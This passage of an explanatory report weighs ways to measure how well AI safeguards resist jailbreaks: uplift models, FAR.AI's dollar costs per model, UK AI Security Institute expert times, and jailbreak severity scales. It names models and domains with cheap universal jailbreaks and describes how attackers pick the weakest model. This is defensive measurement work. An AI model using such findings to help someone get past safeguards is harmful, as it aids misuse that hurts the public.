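Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Without safeguards, a novice would get two requests fulfilled a day. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds a day per request, so two requests now take three days. A 90-day attempt therefore achieves what a 30-day attempt would achieve without safeguards.

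| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | Success with the assistant, no safeguards | Success with the assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Weighted average | | 0.16% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Expected damage per year | | $16 million | $330 million | $60 million |

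The assistant adds $314 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $44 million with them. If the developer tolerates $50 million a year, it can release the assistant with the safeguards.

The margin is thin, though. With twelve attempts a year instead of ten, the added damage would be about $53 million. If 20% of novices were willing to spend 180 days and only 50% stopped at 30, it would be $64 million. Neither change involves the safeguards. The red team measures only E(r). The number of attempts, the novices' patience and the damage per success come from expert judgement and are the weakest inputs. The paper describes the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

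The result also depends on how the evasion time builds up. Suppose a novice needs ten days to find a universal jailbreak that then works on every request and that the developer never blocks. The added damage would be about $250 million, so the safeguards would cut the added damage by only a fifth instead of 86%. A long one-off delay does little to stop someone who is willing to work for months. Bans and repairs matter because they make attackers spend that time repeatedly.

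Some of the model's assumptions are false, as the paper acknowledges. For example, the model treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed, but a published jailbreak would help many novices at once and might attract more of them. The paper argues that a developer can choose versions of these assumptions that overstate the risk. However, a developer that keeps raising false alarms burdens itself needlessly, and people may stop believing it.

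After release, the red team keeps searching, with access to public forums and black markets, and the developer updates the risk estimate. If the risk is forecast to cross the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month. In the paper's simulation, which also uses example numbers, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices still need time to finish their projects. One month is therefore soon enough in that example, but it would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days. The paper leaves such fast attacks as an open problem.

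### What a jailbreak costs to find

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured in dollars how difficult it was to jailbreak four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which the team combined automatically into complete attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

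| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

A single average can hide a weakness in one domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone cost $24. Neither of the two searches found one for Grok 4.5 for biological threats, although a search with expert guidance had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

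The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreaks, then by the rule of three, universal jailbreaks could still make up about 0.3% of all possible attacks. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so up to about 300,000 of these combinations could be undiscovered universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt to the model's last answer. It therefore presents the results as a minimum standard, not as certification that a model is secure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although that model was one of the two that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

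The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Gleave, describes them as spending on API credits, the fees for sending requests to a model. They exclude the attacker's labour and the work of building the software, and they aren't what a jailbreak would sell for. For a novice who had the software, even $14,000 would be less than half the maximum budget in the safety case.

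The figures are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of purchase, or use the results to decide which models need more testing. But an attacker can make the same comparison and choose the cheapest model. The strength of Claude's safeguards makes no difference to someone who can do the whole project with Grok 4.5.

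This complicates the uplift model too. If its baseline includes the help attackers can already get from other companies' models, a weakly protected competitor makes a new assistant appear less harmful. Every developer could then find that its own assistant adds little risk, even though attackers would get far less help if all the models were well protected.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025) used this time to compare models in *State of Jailbreaks* but called it a "pretty rough metric". The next table adds two later results.

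| Target | Expert time |
|---|---|
| A model, using a public attack that the testers already knew | About 10 minutes |
| Another model, released six months later | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other kinds of harm | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026, hacking advice | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 before its launch, cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

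The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the difference between the first two models 40-fold and says its testers have found weaknesses in every system they tested. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards for particular harms. More capable models were only slightly harder to break.

The May figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The figure may refer to GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a jailbreak for that model that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety report, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch.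 OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

These hours are hard to turn into a probability. If the time to find a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, meaning a constant chance of success per hour, a single search that succeeds after seven hours is compatible with an average of 2 to about 280 hours, with 95% confidence. A developer would need many independent searches to learn how often a safeguard withstands a given amount of work.

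The time taken also depends on the testers, who Davies says develop more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. Seven hours this year may therefore represent a stronger safeguard than seven hours last year. The measured time also excludes the work behind whatever the testers knew beforehand. The ten-minute result used an attack that was already public, and it doesn't include the time somebody had spent finding that attack.

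Hours are an even less clear unit when computers do some of the searching. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, yet a few hours of expert work could still find one. GPU hours can't be converted into expert hours at a fixed rate. Costs are also hard to compare. At an invented wage of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200, far below FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,000. That limit applies to random search, and an expert may have a cheaper method.

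Expert time can still show whether a new safeguard is harder to break than the old one, if the same team tests both and starts each test with similar knowledge. It also contributes to the curve E(r) in the safety case. But the developer would have to estimate how much longer a novice would take, and whether the jailbreak would keep working after it was found.

### How severe is a jailbreak?

Cost and time describe how hard a jailbreak is to find, but a jailbreak that takes hours to find may unlock nothing dangerous. After the dispute that led to the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported its publication on 3 July. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

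| Axis | Lowest ratings | Highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target and attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
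| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | It is already public |

The sum of the four ratings determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other ratings. Assessors may raise the final level, for instance if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but may not lower it.

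Adding ratings makes sense if each point multiplies the risk, as on a logarithmic scale. But Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit" and gives no probabilities or expected damage for the levels, so a CJS-3 jailbreak can't be converted into a number of accidents.

The capability gain depends on when the jailbreak is assessed. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when, as the example assumes, no other tool could find the flaw. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

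In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system of its own. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. Both proposals are similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

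Resilient Cyber's July article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats the history of CVSS as a warning. CVSS scores do not show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The article cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines. Similarly, the same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an AI agent that controls a company's servers.

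The article also objects to companies owning the scale that rates their own products. It suggests merging the scale with a scoring system from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The article's writer is a founding member of that OWASP project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also see a conflict of interest, because companies now grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but want an independent body to do the grading, and want similar scales for chemical, biological and other catastrophic risks.

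Even an independent severity scale would rate only jailbreaks that somebody has already found. It could help a developer decide which reports to deal with first, but it gives no estimate of how many jailbreaks remain unreported.

### The equation for campaigns

The functional safety equation multiplies the demand rate by the PFD. With a campaign as the demand, and one more factor for what happens after the safeguards fail, it becomes:

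harmful events per year = campaigns per year × P × H

P is the probability that the people behind a campaign get the help they want, and H is the probability that this help leads to harm. In the invented safety case, ten campaigns a year led to 0.06 harmful events with safeguards. This would happen if, for example, 30% of campaigns succeeded in getting help and 2% of those led to harm. The uplift model subtracts a baseline because some of these events might have happened without the chatbot.

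H works like the mechanical backup on the flare drum, which prevented most accidents even when the main safety function failed. In the earlier biological weapons example, a PFD of 0.005 per campaign limited successes to one every 1,000 years. If one success in ten leads to harm, the same safeguard limits harmful events to one every 10,000 years.

There are good reasons to expect H to be well below 1. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 describes severe harm as the result of a chain of successful steps, with barriers throughout. If a project has five steps, and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of completing each, the project succeeds about 3% of the time. If a chatbot's help raises each chance to 70%, the project succeeds about 17% of the time, more than five times as often.

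P also depends on a chain of successes, because a complex project needs many answers. If an attacker needs 20 answers and a jailbreak works 75% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 without a retry is about 0.3%. With up to three independent tries for each answer, it is about 73%. A universal jailbreak that only just meets FAR.AI's 75% criterion could therefore be enough for a whole project, unless its failures are concentrated on a few requests where it never works.

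A developer also has to average H over successful campaigns, not all campaigns. Suppose nine amateurs each have a 10% chance of getting help and no chance of causing harm with it, while one expert has a 90% chance of getting help and a 20% chance of causing harm with it. The expected number of harmful events is 0.18. Multiplying ten campaigns by the average P (18%) and the average H (2%) gives only 0.036, which is too low because the person most likely to get past the safeguards is also the most able to do damage.

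| Measure | What it requires | Part of the equation it informs | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team effort curves | Time to fulfil a representative set of requests, including bans and repairs | P | Whether the safeguards would outlast most attackers |
| Uplift model | The effort curves, plus estimates of attempts, patience and damage | All three, and the damage per event | Whether to release or restrict a model |
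| Cost of a jailbreak | A shared set of attacks and their running costs | P, for attackers who use those attacks | Which model to buy or test further |
| Expert time | Hours worked and the testers' prior knowledge | P, for skilled attackers | Whether a new safeguard is harder to break |
| Severity scale | The jailbreak's effects, ease of use and availability | Mostly H, partly P | Which jailbreak to fix first |
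| PFD per request | Graded attempts and the mix of requests | P, when a campaign is one request | Whether protection against casual misuse has changed |

None of the tests measures the number of campaigns per year. Using campaigns instead of prompts as the unit avoids having to count billions of messages, but someone still has to estimate how many people are trying.

H also depends on conditions outside the chatbot. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* notes that society can lower the risk by other means, such as securing important infrastructure against cyberattacks. These measures make harm less likely or less severe without changing the safeguards' PFD.

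### Where failures per request remain useful

A rate per request is still easy to use for regression testing, which means running the same attacks on each new version. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

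The comparison is good evidence that Astra's refusal training is stronger against these attacks, but it does not mean that campaigns are five times less likely to succeed. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall only from 99.5% at the higher rate to 59% at the lower.

For casual users who try only once, P is the PFD per request. A developer can track this rate weekly for common problems such as harassment. If it doubles after an update while the requests and the grading stay the same, the safeguard has become weaker. The developer can find this out within days, without estimating how long anyone would keep trying.
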